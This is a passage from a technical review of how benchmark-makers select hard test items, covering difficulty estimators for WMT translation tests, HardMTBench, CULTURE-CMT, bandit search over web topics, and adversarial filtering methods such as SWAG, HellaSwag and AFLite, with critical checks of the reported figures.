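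These figures are rough, because real ratings don't follow a bell curve. The average score depends heavily on a small share of very low ratings, but tau gives a pair of texts rated 97 and 98 the same weight as a pair rated 30 and 98. An estimator can therefore have a respectable tau and still miss the texts with very low ratings. For example, text length has a tau of 0.121, which implies a drop of about 3.5 points for the top quarter, but the actual drop was 1.7. The artificial crowd produced a larger drop than its tau implied, 6.1 points instead of about 5.

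The formula also assumes that r stays the same at the extremes and in a new pool, which is doubtful for a web crawl. The gains for the smallest shares are best treated as estimates of what selection could achieve on clean text.

### WMT25, the first large use

The organisers of WMT25 were the first to build a major test this way. Kocmi and colleagues ran Sentinel-src-25 on every paragraph of their candidate documents, averaged the scores for each document, and kept the hardest documents. They then read the selected texts and removed garbled ones.

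Whole documents were selected so that raters could see each passage in context. Averaging difficulty across a document's paragraphs stops it from ranking high just because it has many of them. But a document with one very hard paragraph and nine easy ones will look easy, and every hard document adds some easy paragraphs to the test set.

A test-maker may have to discard nearly all of the texts collected, as happened with the speech texts. For each source language, the organisers collected about 2,700 YouTube videos, cut a clip of 30 to 50 seconds from each, and transcribed it with a speech recogniser. Difficulty sampling discarded about 90% of the clips, and people then kept about a third of the rest, which leaves roughly 90. The final sets hold 62 clips for English, 59 for Japanese and 86 for Czech. If people rejected the clips with the most extreme predictions more often than the others,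 the real gain was below what the formula gives for the top 10%.

Only news, social media and speech had enough material to select from. The English literary set, for instance, consists of two chapters of one amateur story.

The best system for a language often scored below 90, but on most segments at least one system scored between 90 and 100. This suggests that most of the texts can be translated well and that systems fail on different ones. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it seems, because the organisers aimed to have people rate 18 systems per language pair, and the best of 18 noisy ratings will often be high by luck.

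Kocmi and colleagues give ESA scores by domain for translation from English into 12 languages. In 11 of them, the best system scored highest on literary texts, which had not been selected for difficulty. In Icelandic, it scored one point higher on news. The table compares the averages with those for unselected WMT24 texts from the appendix of *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*. The 2025 averages leave out Maasai, where even the best system averaged 11.5.

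| Domain | Selected for difficulty in 2025? | WMT24, all translations | WMT25, best system per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary | No | 84.7 | 94.5 |
| Social | Yes | 84.7 | 89.0 |
| News | Yes | 86.5 | 87.5 |
| Speech | Yes | 80.3 | 82.8 |

The two columns of scores cover different systems and languages, so only the gaps within a column are worth comparing. In 2024, literary texts scored about the same as social media and slightly below news. In 2025, they scored 5.5 points above social media and 7 above news, and their lead over speech had grown from 4.4 points to 11.7. We would expect this pattern if selection had made the other three domains harder.

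One would also expect this pattern from a single easy story. The 2024 test had eight English literary documents, according to *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), and the 2025 test had two chapters by one amateur author. Kocmi and colleagues suggest another possible cause. Raters who mark errors may give high scores to a literary translation that has no mistakes but loses the author's voice.

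Other changes also complicate the comparison. For English news, the organisers took only opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than event reports, so the news was already harder before the estimator ran. Social-media texts came with screenshots. The number of English speech clips fell from 111 to 62 and that of social-media documents from 34 to 9. Raters saw only the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most. A controlled test would have included a random sample from the same 2025 pool, rated by the same people alongside the selected texts. WMT25 had no such sample, so it is unknown how many points the estimator contributed. The WMT24 trial is clearer evidence that the method works, although its pool was small.

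Selecting hard texts also makes it harder to obtain human reference translations, which reference-based metrics require. The organisers point out that these texts are hard for professional translators too. In 2025, the human translation reached the top-ranked group in only 6 of 15 language pairs.

### Did WMT26 keep the method?

It is unclear from the published plans for the 2026 contest whether the organisers kept difficulty sampling. It does not appear in the task page's long list of changes from the previous year (WMT, 2026), or in the list of main changes in the announcement, *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026). This is weak evidence that they kept it, since the 2025 paper made easy test sets the subject of its title and a return to unselected texts would probably have been listed as a change. The plans do include "dynamic sampling", but this is a way of spreading the human ratings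 over all the submitted systems, not of choosing hard texts.

In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi and colleagues found more segments with major errors on WMT26 than on WMT24. One possible cause is the way the texts were selected. Another is that, under the 2026 plans, each text comes with instructions, such as a glossary or a required level of formality, and failing to follow them counts as a translation error, so a system can fail even on an easy text.

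### Several signals in one hardness score

Sentinel-src learned to estimate difficulty from past ratings. In *HardMTBench*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead set their own criteria for difficulty and had a language model score texts against them. Their benchmark covers translation between Chinese and English in 12 domains that require specialist or cultural knowledge, including law, healthcare, gaming and history.

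They started with 108,554 pairs of Chinese and English texts and cut these to 84,566 by dropping everyday topics such as shopping and filtering out noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro then assigned each pair to a domain, listed its technical terms and gave three scores from 0 to 100: D for the density of specialist knowledge, F for translation difficulty, and C for the correctness of the reference translation. Li and colleagues removed pairs with C below 70 and pairs outside the 12 domains, which left 79,792. They ranked these by a hardness score:

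H = 0.4 D + 0.4 F + 0.2 T

T measures how densely the terms occur. It is 50 times the number of terms per 100 characters of Chinese text, up to a maximum of 100. Texts with fewer than 100 characters are treated as having 100. A text of 200 characters with three terms has a T of 75. If its D is 80 and its F is 70, then H is 32 + 28 + 15, or 75.

Finally, they took the hardest pairs in each domain, up to a quota of 833 or 834. This gave 10,000 pairs, about one in eight of those scored. Each pair is used in both translation directions, so there are 20,000 test items. Two or more bilingual annotators checked a random sample of 600 pairs. They found the reference translation adequate in 95% of them and agreed with the difficulty label in 90%.

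The term count affects the ranking less than its weight in the formula suggests. The selected pairs average 66.9 for D, 64.7 for F and 72.5 for H, which is only possible if T averages about 99. A text of average length reaches the maximum T with four terms. Nearly every selected text has that many, so the ranking among them depends on D and F, which are both ratings by the same language model.

Language-model judges predicted difficulty poorly on the WMT24 texts, so it is worth checking whether H does better. Li and colleagues ran 22 systems on the benchmark and scored them with GEMBA-DA, which prompts a language model (here gpt-oss-120b) for a score from 0 to 100. The seven best systems averaged 91.4 on texts with H between 55 and 60 and 86.0 on texts with H between 85 and 90, while the average for the seven weakest fell from 81.4 to 63.0. The hardness score does track difficulty, at least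 at the top of its range. Below 80 the relation is unclear, and systems scored slightly lower on texts with H under 70 than on those between 70 and 80.

HardMTBench also spreads the systems out more than FLORES-200 does. From Chinese into English, the gap between the best and worst of the 22 systems is 15.7 points, compared with 7.9 on FLORES-200. Most of the increase comes from small models and one commercial engine at the bottom of the table, which scored much lower on HardMTBench. The benchmark is only a little better at telling the best systems apart. The top five lie within 0.74 points of one another on HardMTBench and within 0.56 on FLORES-200. From English into Chinese, the gap among the top five grew from 0.41 to 0.99.

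Li and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that HardMTBench has the widest spread of their three tests on both metrics. For English into Chinese, the only direction in which they also ran WMT25, the gap between the best and worst systems is wider on WMT25 than on HardMTBench: 16.2 points against 14.4 under GEMBA-DA, and 25.7 against 14.2 under xCOMET. They also did not test a random sample from their pool, so the difference from FLORES-200 may come mostly from using specialist text rather than from picking the hardest eighth of it.

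### What quotas protect against

Without quotas, the test-maker would keep the 10,000 pairs with the highest H, whatever their domain. That set would contain many pairs about science and history and very few about sports, because some domains score much higher than others. In the released set, which used quotas to include every domain, average hardness ranges from 61.8 for sports to 82.0 for science and technology.

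That might be acceptable if the high-scoring domains were the hard ones, but mostly they aren't. The table shows the 22 systems' average GEMBA-DA score for eight of the 12 domains.

| Domain | Average hardness H | Average system score |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 82.0 | 87.7 |
| History | 81.8 | 75.7 |
| Healthcare | 77.8 | 90.6 |
| Law | 77.4 | 91.9 |
| Finance | 76.3 | 92.0 |
| Gaming | 69.2 | 85.3 |
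| Film, television and other media | 64.8 | 82.8 |
| Sports | 61.8 | 87.4 |

Over all 12 domains, Kendall's tau between average hardness and actual difficulty is about −0.03, so the hardness score does not predict which domains are hard. History is very hard by both measures. But law, finance and healthcare have high hardness scores and some of the best translations, while media and gaming have modest hardness scores and some of the worst. The reference-based metric xCOMET ranks the same three domains hardest and the same three easiest, so the mismatch is not only due to one judge's scoring. A likely reason is that the judge model counted specialist vocabulary as difficult, whereas current systems translate contracts better than slang or film dialogue.

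Quotas limit the damage from this kind of mistake. The estimator may still rank texts within a domain, but its scores no longer affect how many texts come from each domain. Li and colleagues can also report separate results for each domain because each has over 800 pairs, whereas a few dozen sports texts would be too few.

Selecting equally from each domain makes the test set slightly easier on the data available. When Proietti and colleagues used Sentinel-src-24 to select the hardest quarter of each WMT24 domain, the average scores were 84.1 for news, 80.2 for social media, 78.7 for literary texts and 77.5 for speech. A set with equal numbers from each domain would average about 80.1, only a point higher than the 79.1 for unrestricted selection with the same estimator. The WMT25 organisers used a different kind of quota, aiming for about 9,000 words in every domain.

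If a domain has barely more texts than its quota, the test-maker has to keep nearly all of them, including the easy ones. Quotas also balance only the categories that someone has defined, so the selected texts could still be unusually long or oddly formatted in all 12 domains.

### Checking difficulty with two translations

A predicted difficulty, whether from Sentinel-src or a judge model, is only a guess about how well a system will translate the text. In *CULTURE-CMT*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a check based on actual translations. Their benchmark consists of Chinese social-media comments to translate into English, each with the post it responds to. The comments are hard because they use slang, because their meaning depends on the conversation, or both.

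For each candidate comment, Wu and colleagues generated two translations independently and had a verifier model compare them. The verifier labeled the comment "hard" if the translations differed because of the source, for instance by interpreting a slang term or filling in an unstated subject differently. It used the label "style" if both meant the same thing and differed only in wording or formality. Simply counting differing words would flag easy comments as hard, because two good translations of an easy sentence seldom match word for word. For comments whose difficulty supposedly lay in the context, they also compared a translation made with the surrounding conversation to one made without it, and required the context to change the meaning.

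The automatic steps reduced 40,000 comments to about 10,000, then 5,000, then 3,000 after the comparison of translations. Removing near-duplicates and balancing the set across 21 topics and three kinds of difficulty left 2,205. Three graduate students then reviewed these for difficulty, relevance of the context and sensitive content, and kept 572. Some of the rejected comments must have been hard but unsuitable for other reasons. Even so, the students rejected about three quarters of the comments, which means that the model's "hard" label was far from sufficient for choosing test items.

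The check also misses hard comments that lead both translations into the same mistake, because it only finds comments on which the translations disagree. It would probably miss the sentence about the two nurses, since all three leading systems chose the same wrong Czech word.

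## How can the web be searched for hard topics without scoring everything?

The selection methods described so far score every text in a fixed pool, which nobody can do for the whole web. *Searching for Difficult-to-Translate Test Examples at Scale* (Xu, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of texts to score by searching over topics. If texts on some topics tend to be harder than those on others, scoring a few texts from each topic can show which topics to search further.

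### From a topic to a difficulty score

Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro first builds a tree of topics. It starts with science, business, law, education and culture, and splits each topic into five narrower ones. For example, business leads to finance, which leads to corporate finance. The five levels contain 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 topics. Xu and colleagues dropped the topics for which they could not collect 25 distinct texts, leaving about 3,200.

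To draw a text for a topic, Gemini runs a Google search on the topic and extracts passages of 20 to 40 words from the results. Google Translate, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 then translate the passage into Czech, Chinese, German and Ukrainian. Gemini scores the quality of the translations, and this artificial crowd method gives each text a difficulty from 0 to 100. A topic's difficulty is the average difficulty of the texts that might be drawn from it. Hard topics also yield some easy texts, so a single draw is only a rough guide to a topic's difficulty.

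The revised version of the paper also applies the search to factual questions. A judge model compares each answer with a reference and marks whether it contains a factual mistake. One such mark is an even rougher guide to a topic's difficulty than a score out of 100. If a model gets 40% of the questions on a topic wrong, its measured error rate after one question will be either 0% or 100%.

### Topics as slot machines

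The search is an example of the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). The machines pay out at different average rates, which the gambler can learn only by playing. Testing poor machines uses up coins that could have gone into a good one, but a gambler who settles on a machine too early may never find the best one.

Here each topic is a machine, and a pull means drawing one text and measuring its difficulty. In the usual version of the problem, the gambler wants the highest total winnings, but a test-maker only needs to know which topics are hardest once the budget runs out. This variant is called best-arm identification. The task is to find the *k* topics *t* with the highest expected difficulty E[d(x) | x drawn from t], using at most *B* draws.

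Xu and colleagues compare several ways of choosing the next topic. Brute-force search picks one at random each time. Greedy search draws one text from every topic, then repeatedly draws from whichever topic has the highest average so far. Both cap the number of draws from any one topic. At the end, each method returns the topics with the highest observed averages.

Suppose there are four topics, with true average difficulties of 30 for leases, 20 for railways, 15 for cookery and 10 for football. The searcher doesn't know these averages and has ten draws, with a cap of three per topic. A greedy search might go like this:

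| Draw | Topic | Difficulty of the text | Topic's average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leases | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Railways | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | Cookery | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | Football | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | Cookery | 9 | 17 |
| 6 | Railways | 24 | 21 |
| 7 | Railways | 21 | 21 |
| 8 | Cookery | 11 | 15 |
| 9 | Leases | 38 | 25 |
| 10 | Leases | 31 | 27 |

Cookery looks hardest after the first round because its one text happened to be hard, and a second draw corrects this. Railways then leads until it reaches the cap, which forces the search to try other topics. It eventually returns to leases, whose first text was unusually easy. Without the cap, the search would have kept drawing from railways for as long as the railways average stayed above 17, and might never have found that leases was the hardest topic.

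Greedy search must try every topic before it can use what it has learned. At each draw, epsilon-greedy search instead tries a new topic with probability ε, and otherwise returns to the topic with the highest average so far. In the example, it might draw from leases and cookery, then return to cookery before trying railways. Xu and colleagues set ε to 0.7, so about seven draws in ten go to new topics until none are left.

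### Near-best topics after 4,500 draws

Scoring 25 texts for each of roughly 3,000 topics would take 75,000 draws. The best algorithms found topics almost as hard as the hardest in the set after 4,500 draws, or 6% of that number. Xu and colleagues report a remaining gap of less than 0.1 points. However, a table in the revised paper shows epsilon-greedy at 23.66 after 5,000 draws, against a best possible score of 24.56, so the gap may be closer to 0.9 points. Brute force did very badly, and greedy search without a cap sometimes got stuck on a topic that was only fairly hard.

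The search saves draws mainly by not going back to easy topics. It still tries nearly all of them once: with ε at 0.7, about 3,150 of the first 4,500 draws go to new topics. In simulations with 10,000 and a million topics, it again needed about 1.5 draws per topic to come close to the best, so the number of draws grows in proportion to the number of topics.

When even one draw per topic is too many, an alternative is to search a random subset. *Pure-Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits with General Arm Reservoirs* (2018) tested this with 3,795 options. Searches confined to a small random subset found a fairly good option sooner, but the subset did not contain one very close to the best. Xu and colleagues saw a similar loss when they ran greedy search on a random 10% of their topics. This may be acceptable to a test-maker, since a useful test needs hard topics but not necessarily the hardest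 ones.

In the simulations, each tenfold increase in the number of topics also raised the difficulty of the hardest ones by about 5 points. But Xu and colleagues generated the simulated topics from the distribution of difficulty among the real ones. A language model asked for a million topics would probably produce many near-duplicates, which would make the real gain smaller.

### Where the hundredfold saving comes from

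The revised paper also claims a cost more than 100 times lower than exhaustive evaluation's. That figure comes from a separate cost comparison, not from the 6%, which is a reduction of about 17 times. In that comparison, "top-10 difficulty" is the average difficulty of the ten topics each method returns.

| Draws | Stated cost | Top-10 difficulty, brute force | Top-10 difficulty, epsilon-greedy |
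|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $104 | 16.3 | 19.7 |
| 200,000 | $1,040 | 17.9 | 25.3 |
| 2 million | $10,403 | 18.2 | 31.8 |

Epsilon-greedy reaches 19.7 for $104, while brute force reaches 18.2 for $10,403. The large-budget results are estimates from simulated topics because running the searches would have cost too much.

Brute force is also a weak baseline. It spreads its draws over all the topics, so each average rests on few texts, and the highest averages often belong to topics whose sampled texts happened to be hard. At the stated price per draw, scoring 25 texts for each of the 3,200 real topics would cost about $416 and identify ten topics with an average difficulty of about 25. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the hardest simulated topics are somewhat easier than the hardest real ones. Still, someone with $10,403 and no clever algorithm would do better to search fewer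 topics thoroughly.

The dollar amounts look too low. They add up only if each batch of 25 texts takes three calls to search, three to translate and three to score. At the paper's token prices, scoring twelve translations of each of 20,000 texts separately would cost about $1,500, compared with the $15 in the table. Searching would also cost more, because a method that takes one text from most topics can't spread the price of a query over many texts. If every draw needed its own query, 20,000 draws would cost about $720 in searches, compared with the stated $87. Correcting the scoring costs raises them equally for both methods, so the advantage over brute force remains, but a test-maker should expect to spend more than $104.

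### The hardest topics were all legal

The five hardest topics all came from the law branch of the tree. The table compares them with the domains of three existing tests, translated by the same systems and scored by the same judge. FLORES-101 is an earlier version of FLORES-200.

| Topic or domain | Difficulty | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Prison vs. jail | 39.5 | 29 |
| Leasehold estates | 29.6 | 32 |
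| Future interests in property | 29.5 | 34 |
| Moving a case from state to federal court | 21.2 | 30 |
| Victim impact statements | 21.0 | 34 |
| WMT25, hardest domain (speech) | 17.3 | 145 |
| WMT25, easiest domain (dialogue) | 5.7 | 179 |
| WMT24, hardest domain (social media) | 10.1 | 16 |
| WMT24, easiest domain (news) | 6.4 | 54 |
| FLORES-101, hardest domain (disasters and accidents) | 4.7 | 18 |
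| FLORES-101, easiest domain (sports) | 3.6 | 18 |

The legal passages are harder than those in every existing domain, although they are much shorter than the WMT25 texts. But this compares the top five of about 3,200 topics with whole domains, which nobody had searched for their hardest parts in this way. Xu and colleagues therefore also picked the 25 hardest texts in each domain. For social media in WMT24, these averaged 39.9, level with the prison-and-jail topic, with only 22 words each. In WMT25, they averaged 25.6 for speech and 23.9 for news.

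An old and supposedly easy test already contained a small group of short texts as hard as anything the search found. But once test-makers have found a hard topic, they can draw new texts from it and expect those to be hard too. Picking 25 individual texts by their scores also favors texts that the judge happened to mark harshly, while a topic's average over 25 texts varies less by chance.

Several of the published translations get legal terms wrong. American English distinguishes jails, which hold people briefly or before trial, from prisons, which hold them for longer sentences. One Czech translation used the same word, *věznice*, for both, so the sentence contrasted prisons with prisons. A Chinese translation made the same mistake. Another Chinese translation rendered "battery", the legal term for harmful or offensive physical contact, as an electric battery. A German translation rendered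 the "removal" of a lawsuit to federal court as *Abschiebung*, which means deportation.

An automatic error analysis of 250 selected texts classed 70.7% of the errors as major and 8.0% as critical. Terminology errors made up 47.7% of the total, and accuracy errors 42.3%. Xu and colleagues argue that these proportions reflect the systems' inherent weaknesses, since the search aimed at difficulty in general. A safer conclusion is that they reflect weaknesses on the selected topics, because a set full of legal definitions will naturally produce errors in legal terms.

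The result also seems to conflict with HardMTBench, on which law was one of the domains that systems translated best. But a domain that is easy on average can still contain some of the hardest topics. A likely explanation is that most legal writing uses standard terms in a context that makes their meaning clear, while the passages found by this search often define or contrast terms from American law that have no exact equivalent elsewhere.

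### Hard topics carry over, up to a point

Xu and colleagues took the ten hardest topics for each language and looked up where those topics ranked for the other languages. The table gives the average ranks. The value for a language against itself is always 5.5, the average of ranks 1 to 10.

| Ten hardest topics for | Rank for Czech | Rank for Chinese | Rank for German | Rank for Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
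| Czech | 5.5 | 82.5 | 47.4 | 55.9 |
| Chinese | 190.3 | 5.5 | 313.7 | 100.0 |
| German | 136.3 | 345.4 | 5.5 | 108.8 |
| Ukrainian | 20.5 | 37.6 | 63.5 | 5.5 |

Ten topics picked at random would have an average rank of about 1,600, so even the worst figure, 345.4, is far better than chance. But a single outlier can greatly change an average over only ten topics. For example, nine topics ranked 50th and one ranked 3,000th would average 345.

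The ranks are closer across translation systems. Gemini's ten hardest topics had an average rank of 10.3 for Google Translate and 30.8 for Gemma, and the largest of the six averages was 48.4. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (Zouhar, Xu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that texts written to be difficult for one system were also difficult for others.

Xu and colleagues take this transfer as a sign that difficulty is largely intrinsic to the topic, though they acknowledge that the hardest topics depend on the language and the model. The table supports a weaker claim, that topics that are very hard in one language tend to be harder than average in others. The ten hardest topics for Chinese rank about 314th on average for German, so a test built for one language would miss many of the hardest topics for the other. Similarity between languages does not fully explain the pattern either,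 since the hardest Czech topics rank slightly higher for German than for Ukrainian, which is more closely related to Czech.

The design also can't distinguish a hard topic from one that the judge tends to score too low. Gemini scored every translation, so if it scored legal definitions too low, they would look hard in all four languages. Google developed the judge and all three translation systems, so agreement among these systems is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated ones. Xu and colleagues checked the selected texts with other metrics and report consistent results, but a study of transfer should also include translation systems from other developers.

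### Following earlier failures

A search could avoid trying every topic if similar topics were similarly hard. Xu and colleagues describe a method that relies on this, called a contextual bandit, but list it among methods that may not suit their task. It estimates an untried topic's difficulty from the difficulty of at least two topics that share keywords with it. If the topics that share keywords with "gas welding" are easy, the search can skip texts about gas welding.

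Searching by resemblance worked well for factual questions. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) searched 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs for facts that a given model got wrong. They began with 40 paragraphs from 13 broad categories and used GPT-4o to write 25 questions about each, including rephrasings. When the model failed more than half of a paragraph's questions, they retrieved paragraphs with similar meaning and tested the model on 40 of them. They also stopped searching from a paragraph if the ones it led to proved easy.

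Twenty rounds covered 800 paragraphs, or one in 36,000. The average error rate across the models tested was 38%, compared with 30% for an equal number of questions from *AutoBencher* (2024), an earlier method that also treats benchmark construction as a search. When Song and colleagues chose paragraphs at random instead of retrieving them by resemblance, the error rate barely rose from one round to the next. The contrast with the contextual bandit may be partly due to their measure of resemblance, which compares the meaning of whole paragraphs and not just keywords in topic names. Another possible reason is that a model may lack a whole area of knowledge, whereas a translation often fails because of one particular word.

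The search can only spread outward from failures it has already found, so it will miss any kind of failure that never appears near the starting paragraphs, however common that kind is elsewhere in Wikipedia. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the starting paragraphs affect the result.

### What the search never sees

Xu and colleagues' search covers only a small and particular part of the web. It is limited to topics that the language model generates, starting from five broad academic or professional fields. Each topic also needs a name that works as a Google query, which favors subjects people write explainers about. "Prison vs. jail" works as a query, but careless punctuation and regional slang, which can make a text hard to translate, are not topics in this sense.

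The search results then determine which pages represent the topic. A query about leasehold estates is likely to return pages that explain them, so the score may describe introductory explanations of leases better than actual leases. Finally, the language model extracts passages by generating them, so it can shorten or reword the source text. Xu and colleagues require a source address for each passage, which makes it possible to check for such changes but does not prevent them.

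A set drawn from a few topics also contains less information than its size suggests. Many passages about prisons and jails will test the same pair of words, and a system that learns the right Czech pair could fix most of its errors at once. A standard formula from survey statistics gives an idea of the loss. If *n* texts come in groups of *m*, and the results within a group have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent texts is

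n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 250 texts from ten topics and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 250/13, or the equivalent of about 19 independent texts. Nobody has reported the real correlation, so 0.5 is only an illustration, but even a correlation of 0.1 would give only about 74. Taking one text from each of 250 hard topics would avoid most of this loss, but it would mean including somewhat easier topics.

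A search can also give breadth some weight of its own. *AutoBencher* asks that questions concern things that matter, and that the results reveal something about model rankings that existing tests do not, as well as being difficult. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, alternate between writing questions on topics unlike those already explored and writing variants of questions near known failures. To choose which earlier question to build on, they add a bonus for neglected ones:

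score = p + β√(log N / n)

Here p is the share of a question's offspring that the model failed, n is how many times the search has built on the question, N is the same count for its parent, and β sets the size of the bonus. Suppose N is 22 and β is 0.5. A question with 12 failures in 20 attempts scores 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80, while one with a single failure in two attempts scores 0.50 + 0.62 = 1.12. The search builds on the second question, which gets a larger bonus because it has had fewer attempts.

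Huang and colleagues then grouped the failures by the kind of mistake. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failures on existing benchmarks formed 2 groups and those from the search formed 11. For Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers were 4 and 19. These counts are a rough measure of variety because they depend on a clustering program, which left 32% to 51% of the search's failures ungrouped for the five models with reported figures. The method also requires questions whose answers a program can check by web search or by running code, and most translations have no such answer.

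## How are test items filtered by the failures of existing models?

When questions have known answers, a test-maker can use adversarial filtering instead of predicting difficulty. Models attempt each question, and a program drops the ones they get right. A model used this way is a filter model, though papers often call it the adversary.

Filtering by model failures needs no quality metric, unlike an artificial crowd in translation. But a model can be right or wrong by luck, and its failures may only weakly predict those of other models.

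### Replacing the wrong options

The first version of adversarial filtering, now mainly of historical interest, repaired multiple-choice questions instead of discarding them. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 questions built from video captions. Each question gives the start of a caption, such as a woman sitting down at a piano, and four possible endings. People who write wrong answers tend to leave stylistic clues, such as a typical length or favorite words, which a model can learn without understanding the scene. Zellers and colleagues therefore had a language model generate 1,023 wrong endings for each caption and used filter models to choose among them.

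In each round, a program randomly splits the captions into a training set (80%) and a test set (20%). It trains the filter models on the training set to tell real endings from generated ones. In the test set, it takes wrong endings that the models score as less likely than the real one and replaces two per caption with unused endings that the models score as more likely than the ones they replace. The next round uses a new random split and newly trained filter models.

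The filter consisted of four small models that used surface features, such as sentence length and common words. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance over the rounds of filtering. After crowd workers checked the endings, people answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models of the time answered fewer than 60% correctly.

A new model, BERT, soon reached 86.7%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why by withholding information from it. BERT still got 74.8% when given only the endings, and 60.4% when the words of each ending were also shuffled. Guessing would give 25%. BERT had largely learned to recognise machine-written text, using clues that the small filter models had been too weak to detect.

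Fixing this required a better generator as well as a stronger filter model. With BERT-Large as the filter, its accuracy on endings from the old generator never fell below about 75%, presumably because too few endings were convincing. On endings from GPT, a better generator, its accuracy fell below 30%. The resulting test, HellaSwag, has 70,000 questions based on video captions and how-to articles. People got 95.6% right and BERT-Large got 47.3%. ESIM+ELMo, an older model that had not served as the filter, got 33.3%, compared with 59% on SWAG.

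Human checking made the filtered questions easier. After filtering, BERT got only 25.5% of the video-caption questions right, but people got only 60%, because some of the "wrong" endings were perfectly plausible. Workers then replaced those endings over several rounds, and Zellers and colleagues kept the captions on which workers agreed most. In the final test, people got 94.0% of these questions right and BERT-Large got 51.7%.

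### AFLite, step by step

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced lightweight adversarial filtering (AFLite), which drops whole items and needs no generated text. A WinoGrande question is a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because the ___ is too large", the candidates are "trophy" and "suitcase". Crowd workers wrote the questions in pairs that differ by a small change, such as "large" to "small", which reverses the answer. Other workers checked the questions, and about 53,000 passed.

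AFLite then worked as follows:

1. Fine-tune the text encoder RoBERTa on 5,000 of the questions, with another 1,000 for validation. Discard all 6,000 afterwards.
2. Use RoBERTa to convert each of the remaining 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question.
3. Draw 10,000 questions at random, train a logistic regression (a very simple classifier) to predict the answer from the embedding, and have it predict the answers to all the other questions.
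4. Repeat step 3 with new random draws until there are 64 classifiers.
5. Compute each question's predictability score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
6. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, but only those that score at least 0.75.
7. Return to step 3 with the questions that are left. Stop when a round removes fewer than 500 questions, or when no more than 10,000 remain.

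In symbols, the predictability score of item *i* is

p(i) = (correct predictions for i) / (all predictions for i)

Only classifiers that did not train on an item predict its answer, which in the first round is about 50 of the 64. A high score therefore means that classifiers can predict the answer from patterns in other items.

In a small example with six questions, each question gets eight predictions per round. At most two questions are removed per round, and the threshold is still 0.75.

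| Question | Score in round 1 | Result | Score in round 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8/8 = 1.00 | Removed | | |
| B | 7/8 = 0.88 | Removed | | |
| C | 6/8 = 0.75 | Stays | 5/8 = 0.63 | Stays |
| D | 5/8 = 0.63 | Stays | 6/8 = 0.75 | Removed |
| E | 4/8 = 0.50 | Stays | 4/8 = 0.50 | Stays |
| F | 2/8 = 0.25 | Stays | 3/8 = 0.38 | Stays |

C reaches the threshold in the first round but stays because A and B score higher. In the second round, C's score drops because the classifiers can no longer learn from A and B. D's score rises by chance, so AFLite removes D. The process stops because this round removed only one question, and C, E and F remain.

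On the real data, AFLite removed nearly three quarters of the questions and left 12,282. At 500 per round, this took about 70 rounds.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) later gave a theory for the procedure in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. Ideally, one would find the subset of a given size that gives such classifiers the lowest expected accuracy on questions they did not train on, but there are far too many subsets to search. When all the random draws have the same size, this expected accuracy equals the average predictability score, so removing the highest-scoring items is a reasonable shortcut. In the example, the average score falls from 0.67 in the first round to 0.56 in the second.

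Repeated filtering lowered RoBERTa's score more than a single pass did. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the most predictable items from SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, in one pass with one model, RoBERTa scored 72.1%. It scored 62.6% after full AFLite filtering to the same size.

### Removing shortcuts is a different aim from finding hard items

Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted to measure common sense more accurately by removing questions that a model can answer through an accidental pattern in the data, whether or not the remaining questions were hard. A set of hard items, by contrast, contains whatever models get wrong, for any reason. AFLite can remove a question that a full model has never attempted and keep one that a strong model answers easily. The best model on WinoGrande still got 79.1% when trained on all the available data, compared with 94% for people.

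There is fairly good evidence that AFLite removes shortcuts. In SNLI, a model has to decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A version of RoBERTa that received only the second sentence, and so could not do the task properly, still got 72.0% right on the original data. On the filtered data it got 48.5%, compared with about 33% for guessing, so filtering removed much of the shortcut but not all of it.

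RoBERTa's accuracy with both sentences fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Little of this fall came from training on fewer examples, since RoBERTa still reached 88.3% when trained on a random subset of the same size. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Removing only shortcuts should barely affect human accuracy, so AFLite must also have removed questions that were simply easy, or kept a larger share of unclear ones. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge the first possibility.

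Shortcuts and simple inferences can also be hard to tell apart. In one question that AFLite flagged, a monkey loves playing with the balls but ignores the blocks "because he found them exciting". Sakaguchi and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the positive word goes with the thing the monkey likes, but a person would probably solve it in much the same way.

Both papers filtered the training and test data together. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, adapted AFLite to make an existing test harder. Their classifiers learn only from training items, and each round removes every test item at or above the threshold, with no cap on the number removed. In most cases the first round removed more than half the test. On MNLI, a test similar to SNLI, most models had scored between 80% and 90% before filtering.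 After filtering with the strongest filter model, none scored above 45%. The models' ranking changed with the choice of filter model.

### Writers who have to fool a model

Filtering can also happen while a person is writing the questions, which is called model-in-the-loop collection. The writer submits a draft, immediately finds out whether the filter model answered it correctly, and has an incentive to write questions that the model gets wrong.

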